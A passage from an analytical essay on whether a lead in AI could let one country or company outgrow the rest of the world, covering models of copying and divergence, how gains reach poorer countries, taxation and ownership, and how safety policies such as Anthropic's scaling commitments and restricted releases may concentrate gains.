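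To stop this, the American government would have to ban sales that profit both companies, because each sale also teaches the buyer's country something it can use later. The ban would make the United States poorer in the short run and might hand customers to Chinese companies. Davidson doubts that a democracy would exclude other democracies for this purpose. He sees two ways it could happen anyway. A small group might seize power in a coup and use obedient AI to control the economy, or the United States and its allies might work together to outgrow authoritarian countries, as they have begun to do with export controls on chips. China and its partners could do the same if China led.

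Daniel Kokotajlo thinks this overestimates copying. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that one project might come to dominate even if AI improved gradually. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* revisits that argument and suggests that nobody dominated the world during the Industrial Revolution because spies and imitators had an entire economy to steal from and decades in which to do it. An AI company could keep its ideas to itself, and might only need to do so for a few years or even months.

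Kokotajlo, replying to Davidson, adds that leaks and spying would fall further once AI did the research, because no human employee would know the important secrets. Human engineers would also take about as long as they do now to reverse-engineer a foreign product. If the leader were progressing at 100 times the normal speed, a copy that took a year to produce would be a century of normal progress behind.

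*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a simple model in which the follower advances through its own research and also closes a fixed fraction, δ, of its gap with the leader each month by copying. If the leader's own research adds *g* more points of capability each month than the follower's does, the gap settles at *g*/δ, where copying narrows it each month by as much as the leader's faster research widens it.

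If *g* is 1 point and δ is 5% a month, the gap settles at 20 points. If AI makes research ten times faster but copying stays at human speed, the gap grows to 200 points. If copying also becomes ten times faster, the gap stays at 20. Kokotajlo in effect expects δ to stay low or fall. Davidson expects it to rise, because German engineers would have powerful AI to help them learn from American products.

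Kokotajlo is probably right that secrets would be easier to keep, since a company whose researchers are AI systems has fewer people who can leak or defect. He is less convincing about sales. A single American company with a large lead could instruct its AI not to help foreigners copy its technology, but several competing companies would be tempted to sell that help. Copying therefore stays slow only if the leader has little competition at home and the follower's own AI is far behind, or if a government intervenes.

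### Breakaway blocs and the resources of space

Partners in a winning coalition would also have to worry about being excluded later. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

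He thinks a coalition might go ahead anyway, because people take similar risks when they stage coups, and because AI might make it possible to promise credibly never to split again. He finds two other replies more persuasive. A shared commitment to democracy might hold the partners together, and a single country has a government that can stop half of its economy from breaking away. The second reply does not apply to a coalition, which has no such government. A coalition is also the most likely way for the leader to start with a majority, so this objection deserves more weight than he gives it.

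A leader could also grow by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest might multiply its output enormously if it did not run out of raw materials. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources, because other countries would notice and try to claim their own share.

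Even a proportional division of space resources, which would not create a lead, could make a temporary one permanent. Technology presumably has limits, and once the leader reached them the others would catch up. Davidson points out that a country with 90% of world output could claim 90% of the solar system's resources before then. Its rivals might later match its technology, but they would still have only a tenth of the resources.

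Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only by making a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He does not know whether a country would make that effort or succeed at it, and he considers it possible but unlikely that a single company could outgrow everyone else. A country might therefore become the single beneficiary through economic growth without violence, but only if its government, or whoever has taken its place, chose to make this effort and pay for it.

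### When a lead feeds itself

Davidson's formula leaves out many things that might widen or narrow a lead, such as how widely businesses use AI and how much hardware they have to run it. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the RAND Corporation, includes these in a model of two competing blocs. He calls a temporary lead a first-mover advantage. It becomes a decisive economic advantage only if the lead starts to reinforce itself.

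The size of a lead does not show whether it will last, since a large lead may shrink every year and a small one may keep growing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, attribute an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage. In Sytsma's terms, a lead could be overwhelming but temporary.

Sytsma measures every gap as the logarithm of a ratio between the leader and the follower. The gap in income per person is

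y = ακ + (1 − α)(x + z)

where κ is the gap in capital per person, *x* is the gap in the quality of technology, and *z* is the gap in deployment, meaning how much AI labour each bloc puts to work. The weight α is capital's share of income, which he sets at 0.3.

Say the leader has twice as much capital per person as the follower, technology that is three times as good, and twice as much effective labour per person because it uses more AI. Its income per person is then 2^0.3 × (3 × 2)^0.7, or about 4.3 times the follower's. If investors respond to the leader's higher productivity by building more factories there, the capital and income gaps both grow to sixfold.

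Three equations describe how the gaps change once the initial head start is over. The hardware gap is *h*, and dx/dt means the speed at which *x* changes:

- Technology: dx/dt = λ₁x + βz
- Deployment: dz/dt = λ₂z + ρx − τ × max(z − h, 0)
- Hardware: dh/dt = λ₃h + μy

Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks by itself. If λ₁ is negative, the follower catches up in technology through copying and its own research, and a value of −0.14 halves the gap in about five years. If λ₁ is positive, the gap widens because better AI helps the leader build better AI.

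The other terms link the gaps together. Using AI widely produces experience that improves it (β), and better AI is worth using more widely (ρ). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ). The τ term holds deployment back when the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, and hardware then also replaces deployment in the technology equation.

When there is plenty of hardware, the gaps shrink over time only if

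λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ

Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so each gap would shrink by almost a fifth every year if nothing else were happening. The product λ₁λ₂ is then 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, so the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the gaps eventually grow by about 10% a year. Because the gaps are logarithms, a twofold lead would at that rate become fourfold after seven years and sixteenfold after fourteen.

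Sytsma calls this second case a development flywheel, or deployment flywheel. It does not require self-improving AI. The follower copies the leader's technology throughout, but the leader still pulls away because it learns faster from using AI than the follower does from copying.

An intelligence explosion is a more direct route. Here λ₁ is positive, and λ₂ is always negative in Sytsma's simulations. Their product is therefore negative, so the second part of the condition fails and even a small lead grows.

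The remaining way for the leader to pull ahead is through hardware. A shortage of chips or electricity can widen its lead, even though the shortage might be expected to slow it down, because the leader has more money to spend on relieving the shortage. With more hardware, it can use more AI, improve its technology and earn still more. If capital adjusts quickly, this loop widens the gap when βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ). For example, if λ₁ is −0.1, λ₃ is −0.2, μ is 0.1 and β is 0.5, the left side is 0.05 and the right side is 0.01, so the gap widens.

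*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a short essay in which Sytsma explains the model, uses DeepSeek to illustrate how the gaps between countries in deployment and hardware can widen while the gap between their best AI models closes. Many people took DeepSeek's R1 model as proof that China was catching up despite having fewer advanced chips, but matching a rival's AI model does not give a country the data centres to run it everywhere.

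### What the simulations found

Since nobody knows the true parameter values, Sytsma drew each one at random from a plausible range, 4,000 times. He varied the leader's head start between 3 and 24 months and let capital adjust either quickly or slowly. He then counted how many runs reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years.

| Length of head start | Capital adjusts quickly | Capital adjusts slowly |
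|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

If two blocs start level and a 100-fold gap opens over 20 years, the leader's economy has grown about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. If the blocs have equal populations and the leader then spends a tenth of its output on hardware, its annual hardware spending is ten times the follower's entire output.

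A 100-fold gap in output per person would still leave other countries with part of the world economy. If the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people, produced 100 times as much per person as everyone else, its share of world output would be about 81%.

The lead eventually disappeared in about 20% of runs, however long the head start was, though a longer head start made the gap more extreme. In the remaining runs, the gap was growing but did not reach 100-fold within 20 years, and the leader's income was on average only 30% higher than the follower's. These runs also count as decisive economic advantages under Sytsma's definition, although few people would notice a gap that small.

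An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Hardware reinvestment drove the gap in 80 of the other 82 runs, and the flywheel did so in only two. Flywheels were rare because the leader usually ran short of hardware as it used more AI, and reinvestment then became the main driver. *Decisive Economic Advantage* gives a median time to the 100-fold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, although the fastest runs with an explosion took only three years.

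### Why these shares are not probabilities

One bloc becomes 100 times richer than the other in about half of the runs in the table, but that share depends on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose and is not an estimate of how likely the outcome is. He drew each parameter uniformly, so every value in its range was equally likely. The range for the technology feedback λ₁ runs from −0.3 to 0.5, and 0.5 of its 0.8 width lies above zero. About 62.5% of the runs therefore started with technology that improves itself because of where he set the ends of the range, not because of any evidence that this is likely.

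The top of the range rests on several guesses. Sytsma starts from an estimate that improvements in AI software currently double effective computing power every six months, and assumes that automating the research would make this four times faster. He also assumes that half of software progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the extra speed remains after rivals copy the improvements. These assumptions put the top at about 0.5. If only a tenth of the extra speed remained, the top would be about 0.2, and 40% of the range would be self-reinforcing instead of 62.5%.

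His counts allow a rough correction. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λ₁, and 1,942 of these (78%) reached the 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, or about 5%. Someone who gives self-reinforcing technology a 10% chance and accepts all the other ranges would therefore put the probability of a 100-fold gap at about 13%. If they gave self-reinforcing technology a 50% chance, that probability would be about 42%.

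Even these figures are not forecasts, because Sytsma let β and ρ take any value between 0 and 1, as no historical evidence exists for either. He also drew all the parameters independently, although some of them probably move together, and kept every feedback constant for 20 years. He notes that if the follower copied more intensively as it fell further behind, the gap would become very large but eventually stop growing.

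In Sytsma's simulations, a lead in AI can grow even without an intelligence explosion, but under their assumptions it rarely becomes extreme within 20 years. Most of the disagreement about economic domination is therefore about whether AI will substantially speed up its own improvement and whether the leader can keep the benefit to itself.

### Whether the follower could stop it

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower reacts once the leader's income is five times its own. In what he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to expand its hardware. In ecosystem containment, the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules on public purchasing.

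| Policy begun at a fivefold gap | 100-fold gap averted, with an intelligence explosion | 100-fold gap averted, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |

Denial does little against an intelligence explosion because it barely slows the self-improvement that drives it. The medium version lowers λ₁ by only 0.04, for example from 0.3 to 0.26, so the leader's technology still improves itself. On average this delays the 100-fold gap by less than a year, compared with about five years in the other cases. Without an explosion, the lead depends on income, hardware, use and learning, each feeding the next, and weakening several of these at once can reverse the lead.

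Strong denial averts about a quarter of the explosion cases if the follower starts earlier, when the gap is smaller. Sytsma concludes that the timing of denial matters more than its strength, but this fits the explosion cases better than the others. Without an explosion, strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points, though these results come from only about 80 runs.

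It is harder to say how a follower would do any of this. A country with a fifth of its rival's income per person cannot cut off the rival's chips unless it controls something the rival needs. Under existing controls on advanced chips, the leader restricts the follower. Denial is more realistic for a follower with powerful allies in the supply chain, but Sytsma leaves alliances out.

### What the model leaves out

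Sytsma assumes that AGI can do everything human workers do, works reliably and stays under its operators' control. These assumptions fit a world in which AI is safe, but they remove some of the obstacles that might slow a leading country. As long as people are needed for part of the work, extra AI adds less to output and the feedbacks are weaker. He finds that this changes the speed and shape of the divergence but does not necessarily prevent it.

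The model also omits politics. Voters might resist rapid automation, governments might tax it, and third countries might side with the follower. Any of these could change the feedbacks, which the model holds fixed.

The country with the most advanced AI might also not lead in the wider economy. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the United States and China. While AI mainly helps people do their jobs, the United States keeps a stable lead in output. Once AI works independently, growth depends more on how many AI agents a country has and how capable they are, and China shows strong potential to catch up. That result depends on China's agents continuing to multiply and improve quickly, so it is not a forecast, and neither is Sytsma's. But it shows that the follower could narrow the gap when AGI replaces human labour, the same setting in which Sytsma describes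 a runaway lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* itself acknowledges that China's ability to build and deploy on a large scale could give it an advantage even without the best models.

Trade may be the most important omission from Sytsma's model. Capital flows between the two blocs, but they have no other explicit trade, so the leader never sells its AI to the follower. Sytsma accepts that such exports could benefit both sides and might make the follower less inclined to develop its own AI. The follower could then become much richer while falling further behind the leader.

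## How the gains reach countries that do not lead

Most countries will buy the best AI rather than build it. Sytsma's model leaves out these sales, but they are the main way gains reach the rest of the world without an agreement to share them. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, distinguish this passive spread through markets from deliberate schemes to share benefits.

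### What spreads without an agreement

Countries that do not lead in AI benefit most directly from cheaper services. A farmer in Kenya can already get weather and planting advice on a basic phone, according to Inter Press Service's *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026). If AI drafts a contract for $1 when a lawyer would charge $50, the client saves $49, and people who could never afford the lawyer get a contract too. Competition between companies selling similar models would push the price towards the cost of running them, while a monopolist might charge $40, leaving the client a saving of only $10.

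Companies abroad can also use imported AI to produce more. Suppose a Vietnamese manufacturer pays an American company 30 a year for an AI system that raises its output by 100. Vietnam keeps the other 70, although nobody there helped to develop the system. If the American company had no competitors, it might charge 90, which would leave Vietnam with 10.

Open-weight models limit such price rises, because customers can switch to a free model that is only some months behind. Nobody can take back a model that users have already downloaded. But running one still requires chips, electricity and data centres. *Unlocking the Potential*, an IMF study of sub-Saharan Africa (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), warns that this infrastructure may remain expensive and concentrated. Companies might also stop releasing new open models. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht writes that Chinese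 companies seem to be giving up on open releases.

Foreigners can own part of the companies that profit from AI. If a state investment fund holds 1% of a company that makes $500 billion a year in profit, the fund's share is $5 billion, wherever the company has its headquarters. This mostly helps people and governments that already have savings.

AI also needs copper, electricity and manufactured parts for data centres and robots, so countries that sell these would earn more as demand rose. Leicht points out that a brilliant design for a drug or a drone has no effect until somebody makes it. He therefore thinks manufacturing skills in Germany, Italy and Japan, and biotech production in India, could remain valuable.

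How long the gains reach countries that do not lead depends largely on whether robots can do physical work. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from a philanthropic funder, concedes that if AI automates only office work, poor countries with many young people could specialise in physical work and sell the results abroad. If robots do that work as well, these countries would have to rely more on minerals, energy and tourism, and foreign companies may own the mines.

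### Cheap labour and uncertain access

Several of today's rich countries began their rise by making cheap goods with cheap labour. AI could close that route. Coefficient Giving imagines a robot that replaces one worker and costs $50,000 a year. An employer in Seattle who pays the worker $65,000 would save $15,000 a year by using it. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the same worker costs $2,000, so an employer who used the robot would lose $48,000 a year.

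Low wages thus delay automation in Malawi, but they also protect its exports for a while. If the robot's cost halved every three years, it would take about 14 years to fall to $2,000. After that, a factory in Seattle could match Malawian labour costs. The delay might be shorter, because workers in richer countries usually produce more per hour, so the gap in labour cost per item is smaller than the gap in wages. People who sell office services over the internet would probably lose their advantage even sooner, since software can replace them without a robot.

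Imported AI also leaves its users dependent on the supplier. Leicht reports that when Anthropic released its Mythos model to a limited group in April 2026, the initial list included no companies or governments outside the United States. When Anthropic wanted to expand the list, the American government intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power. By late May, according to Leicht, a few American companies had a two-month head start.

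He expects similar delays in the future. American developers worry that customers will copy or misuse their models, and that there will not be enough computing power for everyone. Each worry is a reason to serve trusted American buyers first.

### What a delay costs

Suppose one country follows the same growth path as another, but *D* years later. If the leading country grows at a steady rate *g*, it is (1 + *g*)^*D* times as rich as the other.

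| Growth at the frontier | 2-month delay | 2-year delay | 5-year delay | 10-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.003 times | 1.04 times | 1.10 times | 1.22 times |
| 10% a year | 1.02 times | 1.21 times | 1.61 times | 2.6 times |
| 20% a year | 1.03 times | 1.44 times | 2.5 times | 6.2 times |

At today's growth rates, adopting a technology ten years late leaves a country about a fifth poorer than the leader. If growth rose to 20% a year, the same delay would leave it with less than a sixth of the leader's income.

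In the table, a permanent two-month delay leaves the leader's income only about 3% ahead even at 20% growth, and the ratio stays there unless growth speeds up or the delay lengthens. Leicht's fear that the effects of such a delay could quickly compound makes more sense where AI systems compete directly. In financial trading or cyber defence, a system has to be as good as the opponent's, and two months could decide who wins.

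Poor countries have usually waited much longer than two months for such gains. In 1800, Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's, and today it is about a twenty-fifth. Coefficient Giving uses this history to introduce a model of what poor countries would lose from a similar delay if AI greatly accelerated growth in the richest economies.

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, sets out the mathematics. The economy consists of many tasks, and a company gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine costs less than a worker. Machines become cheaper at the same rate everywhere, but poor countries automate later because their workers cost less and their machines cost more to finance, power and maintain. The delay in years is

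D = h × log₂(R)

Here *h* is the time machine costs take to halve, and *R* is how many times more machines cost, relative to labour, in the poor country than in the rich one. If costs halve every three years and *R* is 10, the delay is about ten years.

The central result holds only if AI accelerates growth in the frontier economies and poor countries later receive the same boost. In the main scenario, frontier growth rises from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years as machines take over all remaining human work. The 18% figure comes from a full-automation scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh.

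Latham-Proença bases the ten-year delay partly on a study by Diego Comin and Marti Mestieri of 25 technologies in 139 countries. Slow adopters got the internet about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. After a technology arrived, non-Western countries used it on average 47% as intensively as Western ones. Latham-Proença adds a few years to the arrival times to allow for this lower use.

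He then compares two futures for the same developing countries, one in which the boost arrives immediately and one in which it arrives ten years late. If *B* is the full boost to annual growth, the ratio between their incomes eventually settles at

e^(B × D) = e^(0.16 × 10) ≈ 4.95

The delayed countries need 25 years to get the full boost, and their average income is then about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. The calculation covers 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, which Latham-Proença counts as part of the frontier.

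The delayed countries would still be much richer than they are now. Under the same settings, their average income would rise from $4,200 to about $22,000 in 25 years. It would reach about $8,000 if AI added nothing to growth and about $108,000 if there were no delay. Income in the frontier economies would rise about 23-fold over the same period, so the poor countries would fall much further behind in relative terms.

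The size of the loss depends heavily on how much work machines take over and how long the delay lasts. The table shows how many times higher incomes would eventually have been without the delay.

| Share of remaining human work automated | Final frontier growth | 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.7% a year | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |
| 75% | 12.1% a year | 1.7 times | 2.7 times | 7.5 times |
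| 100% | 18% a year | 2.2 times | 5.0 times | 25 times |

Latham-Proença does not claim to know which row is right, and he calls the central number "too fragile for a literal bet". Cheaper machines would both speed up automation and shorten the delay, so a very fast transition is unlikely to go with a very long delay. But some countries might never receive the full boost, for example because their electricity supply stayed unreliable, and the loss would then be larger than the model's estimate.

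The model also leaves out trade, international investment and the ownership of AI, which include most of the channels that could spread gains. It does not determine what happens after 25 years. If growth stays high everywhere, the gap remains, but if the boost fades, the delayed countries catch up. They could also close the gap by growing faster than the frontier, which would be easier if growth came mainly from ideas they could copy freely rather than from expensive machines.

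### What the IMF expects from AI

IMF economists also expect AI to widen income gaps, but by far less. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) estimated each country's productivity gains based on how much of its work AI could affect, how well prepared it was to use AI, and whether it had access to it. They then entered these estimates into a model of the world economy. In their two main scenarios, every country has unrestricted access.

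| Increase in GDP after ten years | High productivity gains | Low productivity gains |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies outside the EU and Switzerland | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Poor countries gain less partly because more of their people work in farming and manual jobs. AI could substantially affect up to 60% of jobs in advanced economies, but only 26% in low-income countries. China is well prepared for AI, but its large manufacturing sector reduces its gain.

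The United States gains twice as much as low-income countries in this table, but the ratio between their incomes rises by less than 3% in ten years. Latham-Proença's much larger gap comes from assuming that machines eventually do all the work. Cerutti and colleagues assume that AI raises American productivity by at most 4.3% over a decade, so their estimates are the better guide to AI with modest effects but do not describe a world with AGI.

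In another scenario, low-income countries and emerging economies other than China have only limited access to AI technology. This halves their productivity gains, and the effect on American output becomes more than three times the effect on output in low-income countries. Better preparation in poorer countries narrows the gap but does not close it.

In the model, AI raises productivity in services seldom traded across borders, such as health and education, more in the United States than elsewhere, which lowers American prices relative to those in other countries. The dollar weakens slightly, so American goods become cheaper for foreign customers, but producers in poorer countries find it harder to compete with these goods.

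Schindler and colleagues estimate that AI could raise productivity in sub-Saharan Africa by 0.2% to 2.1% over ten years. The low figure assumes that present conditions continue, including unreliable electricity, costly internet access and a shortage of technical skills. In the best case, GDP would be about 4% higher. The range is wide partly because of uncertainty about AI itself, and partly because the outcome depends on what African governments do to remove these obstacles.

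Access to AI alone may achieve little. *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026) found that countries have narrowed gaps in schooling and capital more easily than gaps in productivity. It estimates that an economy in the lowest productivity group takes about 65 years to leave that group if its human capital is below a certain threshold, and about 25 years if it is above. AI could reinforce this divide if it mainly helps skilled workers and capable companies. It could also narrow the divide by making the missing skills cheaper to acquire, for instance by teaching factory staff to run equipment that now requires a foreign engineer.

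### Who uses AI now

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) estimates that, between the first and second halves of 2025, the share of people using generative AI rose from 22.9% to 24.7% in the Global North and from 13.1% to 14.1% in the Global South. The gap grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, although use remained about 1.75 times as common in the North as in the South.

A country can evidently lead in using AI without leading in building it. *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that 17.8% of the world's working-age population was using AI by early 2026. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, at 70.1%, while the United States, which builds most of the leading models, ranked 21st, at 31.3%.

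These figures show only what share of working-age adults have tried AI. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), Microsoft estimates them from data on its own software and counts anyone who visited one of 19 AI tools during the period, regardless of how much they used it or for what.

Countries differ much more in how heavily they use AI. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that in May 2025, ChatGPT visits per internet user were nearly 50 times as high in high-income countries as in low-income countries. This fits the pattern Comin and Mestieri found for earlier technologies, which reached poor countries fairly quickly but remained less heavily used there.

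### The permanent periphery

Leicht argues that the 193 countries without a leading AI developer could fall behind permanently, even if AI is safe. He assumes that AI keeps improving, that American companies take most of the profits, and that wealth and power go to whoever uses the best AI most effectively. Foreigners who lose their jobs, unlike Americans who do, could not vote for a government that taxes the American AI companies and redistributes the money.

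Countries on this periphery would still get richer. But their exports, such as Japanese machines and Milanese suits, would buy an ever smaller share of the world's output, and their governments would have less and less to offer in negotiations. Eventually, these countries would be too weak militarily and industrially to resist what stronger states wanted.

Leicht thinks a middle power is most likely to end up there by trying to become self-sufficient. A government that fears losing access to American AI might require its companies to use a weaker domestic model. This would make the companies' products less competitive, so the government would have to protect those companies as well, and then the companies that buy from them. Taiwan and South Korea once sheltered their industries and successfully returned to world markets, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time.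 Leicht doubts that ageing European countries could do the same.

He also suggests how some countries could escape. AI developers depend on ASML for chipmaking machines, on South Korea for high-bandwidth memory and on Taiwan for chips. Other countries could offer land, electricity and political support for American data centres in return for guaranteed access to the models they run. Breaking such a deal would be costly for the United States because it would lose computing power its companies had already paid for. Each side would have some leverage over the other, since the host could cut off the electricity and the United States could cut off access to the models.

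A large market can also give a country leverage. Wiaterek and Snoeij note that India is OpenAI's second-largest market and might be able to demand access to the best models and help building its own.

Controlling a bottleneck gives a country leverage, but perhaps not for long. Very capable AI might help the United States quickly work out ASML's know-how. Such countries should therefore bargain early, before the leader has a substitute. Leicht accepts that no economic advantage is permanent, but thinks the income from one at least gives a country time to find the next.

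That concession also weakens his argument that the periphery will be permanent. If no economic position lasts, the leader may lose its position too, unless it uses its temporary advantage to stop others from catching up. Leicht's essay is most convincing as a warning that middle powers could lose much of their influence for decades. It is less useful for poor countries, most of which lack a company like ASML or a market the size of India's.

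### Who could tax or own a share

Governments can turn private gains into public ones by taxing AI income or by owning the companies that earn it. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2026) asks how productive AI would have to be for a government to fund payments worth 11% of GDP with it. In a model based on the American economy, a government that captures about 15% of AI income needs AI to make automated tasks 5.6 times as productive as before. A government that captures 33% needs a 3.2-fold increase.

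Capturing a still larger share of AI income brings smaller returns. If costs stayed the same, Nayebi's formula implies that capturing all of it would lower the requirement only to about one and a half times. Reducing payments to 5% of GDP also lowers the requirement, to 3.3 times with 15% capture and 1.9 times with 33%.

These calculations assume that the government can tax the income. The American government can tax American AI companies at home, but a country that imports AI has to tax mainly what its own companies gain from it. The Vietnamese manufacturer produced 100 more and paid 30 for the AI, which left 70 in Vietnam. A 20% tax on that 70 would raise 14, and a 10% tax on the payment abroad would raise 3, for a total of 17. If the supplier charged 90, the same taxes would raise only 11, and most of the income would be beyond Vietnam's power to tax.

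The leader's government and the governments of importing countries have opposite interests in competition among AI suppliers. Nayebi finds that concentrated AI markets make public payments easier to fund because they raise profits, which helps a government that can tax those profits. An importing country usually benefits when several suppliers compete and prices fall. It could raise its tax on foreign suppliers, but they might pass the cost on to customers, shift their profits elsewhere or leave, and a threat to leave would put more pressure on Malawi than on India.

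Ownership avoids some of these problems. Nayebi points to Singapore and Abu Dhabi, whose governments can earn money from public investments as well as taxes. Such a state could buy shares in foreign AI companies and receive part of their profits without taxing them. Poor countries rarely have enough to invest this way, though some could demand shares in return for mining rights or sites for data centres.

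Shares would not give these governments much control over the AI. The leading country's government could tax the profits before foreign owners received anything, and in a serious dispute it could freeze their holdings.

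## Whether competition over safety can still concentrate the gains

The companies that would earn most of this income increasingly say that they compete on safety. Some try to be the safest, hoping to win staff, customers and public trust. Others justify moving fast by arguing that a careful developer has to stay ahead of careless ones. Even if these forms of safety-focused competition produce safe AI, the measures that made it safe could leave a few companies, or one, with most of the gains.

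Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls his version of competition over safety a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. In practice, it is hard to separate this competition from competition to be first. Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he also writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that his approach works better for the company in the lead, even though being ahead speeds up the whole field.

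Competition to be the safest does not have to concentrate the gains from AI. If a company publishes a better way to test its models, every rival can use it. But safety also takes time and money. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind faster ones, and there is little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

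### A lead as the condition for caution

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped that commitment. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and careful ones would no longer be able to study safety.

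The new promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
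| Every competitor at this level has strong safety measures | To delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good |
| Some competitor at this level lacks strong safety measures, or Anthropic cannot tell | No promise to delay |

The two conditions for a pause are therefore a lead and strong evidence that all rivals are safe. The last row describes the situation that worries people most, a close race with a careless rival. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

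*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, plays down how much was lost. Earlier versions of the policy already said that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones, but the post acknowledges that the company let people believe its commitments were more binding than that.

A company that reasons this way has a safety motive for wanting a long lead. Suppose it needs 12 months to make a new model safe. With a four-month lead, it can delay for only four months before a rival catches up, so it needs a 12-month lead to finish the work. If capability doubles every four months, a 12-month lead makes the company eight times as capable as its nearest rival. Until it has that lead, a careful developer would behave much like a company seeking a monopoly.

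A company that spends all of a 12-month lead on safety has no lead left at the end, so keeping the promise would mean giving up the advantage that made it possible. The promise's weak point is that Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The new policy gives it a similar reason to underestimate its lead.

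### Who gets the dangerous capabilities

A developer can also release a model, or its riskiest functions, only to selected users, but someone has to decide which users to trust. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, filters block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, but trusted users can get exemptions.

When a company limits access to a model for safety reasons, its government can quickly end up deciding which countries benefit. Claude Mythos' cyber abilities made a general release risky, and its first list of users was entirely American. Leicht reports that the US government intervened when Anthropic wanted to extend the list. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that the government had intervened twice within five weeks to restrict or delay access to frontier models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports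 that in June the president also ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine such models before their public release.

How much the others lose depends on what the chosen users do with their access. Suppose a model finds 1,000 security flaws, 800 in common software such as browsers and 200 in systems that individual banks or ministries built for themselves. Once the software makers fix the 800, people everywhere are safer, including those without access to the model. But the 200 would be found only where somebody was allowed to run the model. A foreign ministry with its own system would have to wait for access or for a comparable open-weight model, which attackers could download on the same day. AISI put the wait for an open-weight model at four to seven months for cyber tasks.

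Restricted release is therefore fairer than it looks when the recipients use the model to repair systems that everyone shares. It is much less fair when they use it for their own systems, and worse still if a government with access uses it to attack one without it.

Protecting models from theft has a similar side effect. For its most dangerous categories, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 standard, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal a model. Security that stops terrorists from stealing a model also stops a follower from copying the leader. In the simulation of copying in *Agreements Have a Clock*, if better security halved the share of the gap between leader and follower that copying closes each month, from 5% to 2.5%, the gap would settle at 40 points instead of 20.

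Anthropic allows an exception for developers that accept a credible set of common safety rules. These developers would not have to treat each other as threats to their models, so they could somewhat relax the security between them. This alone would not give any of them a right to a rival's technology.

### The fixed cost of audits and security

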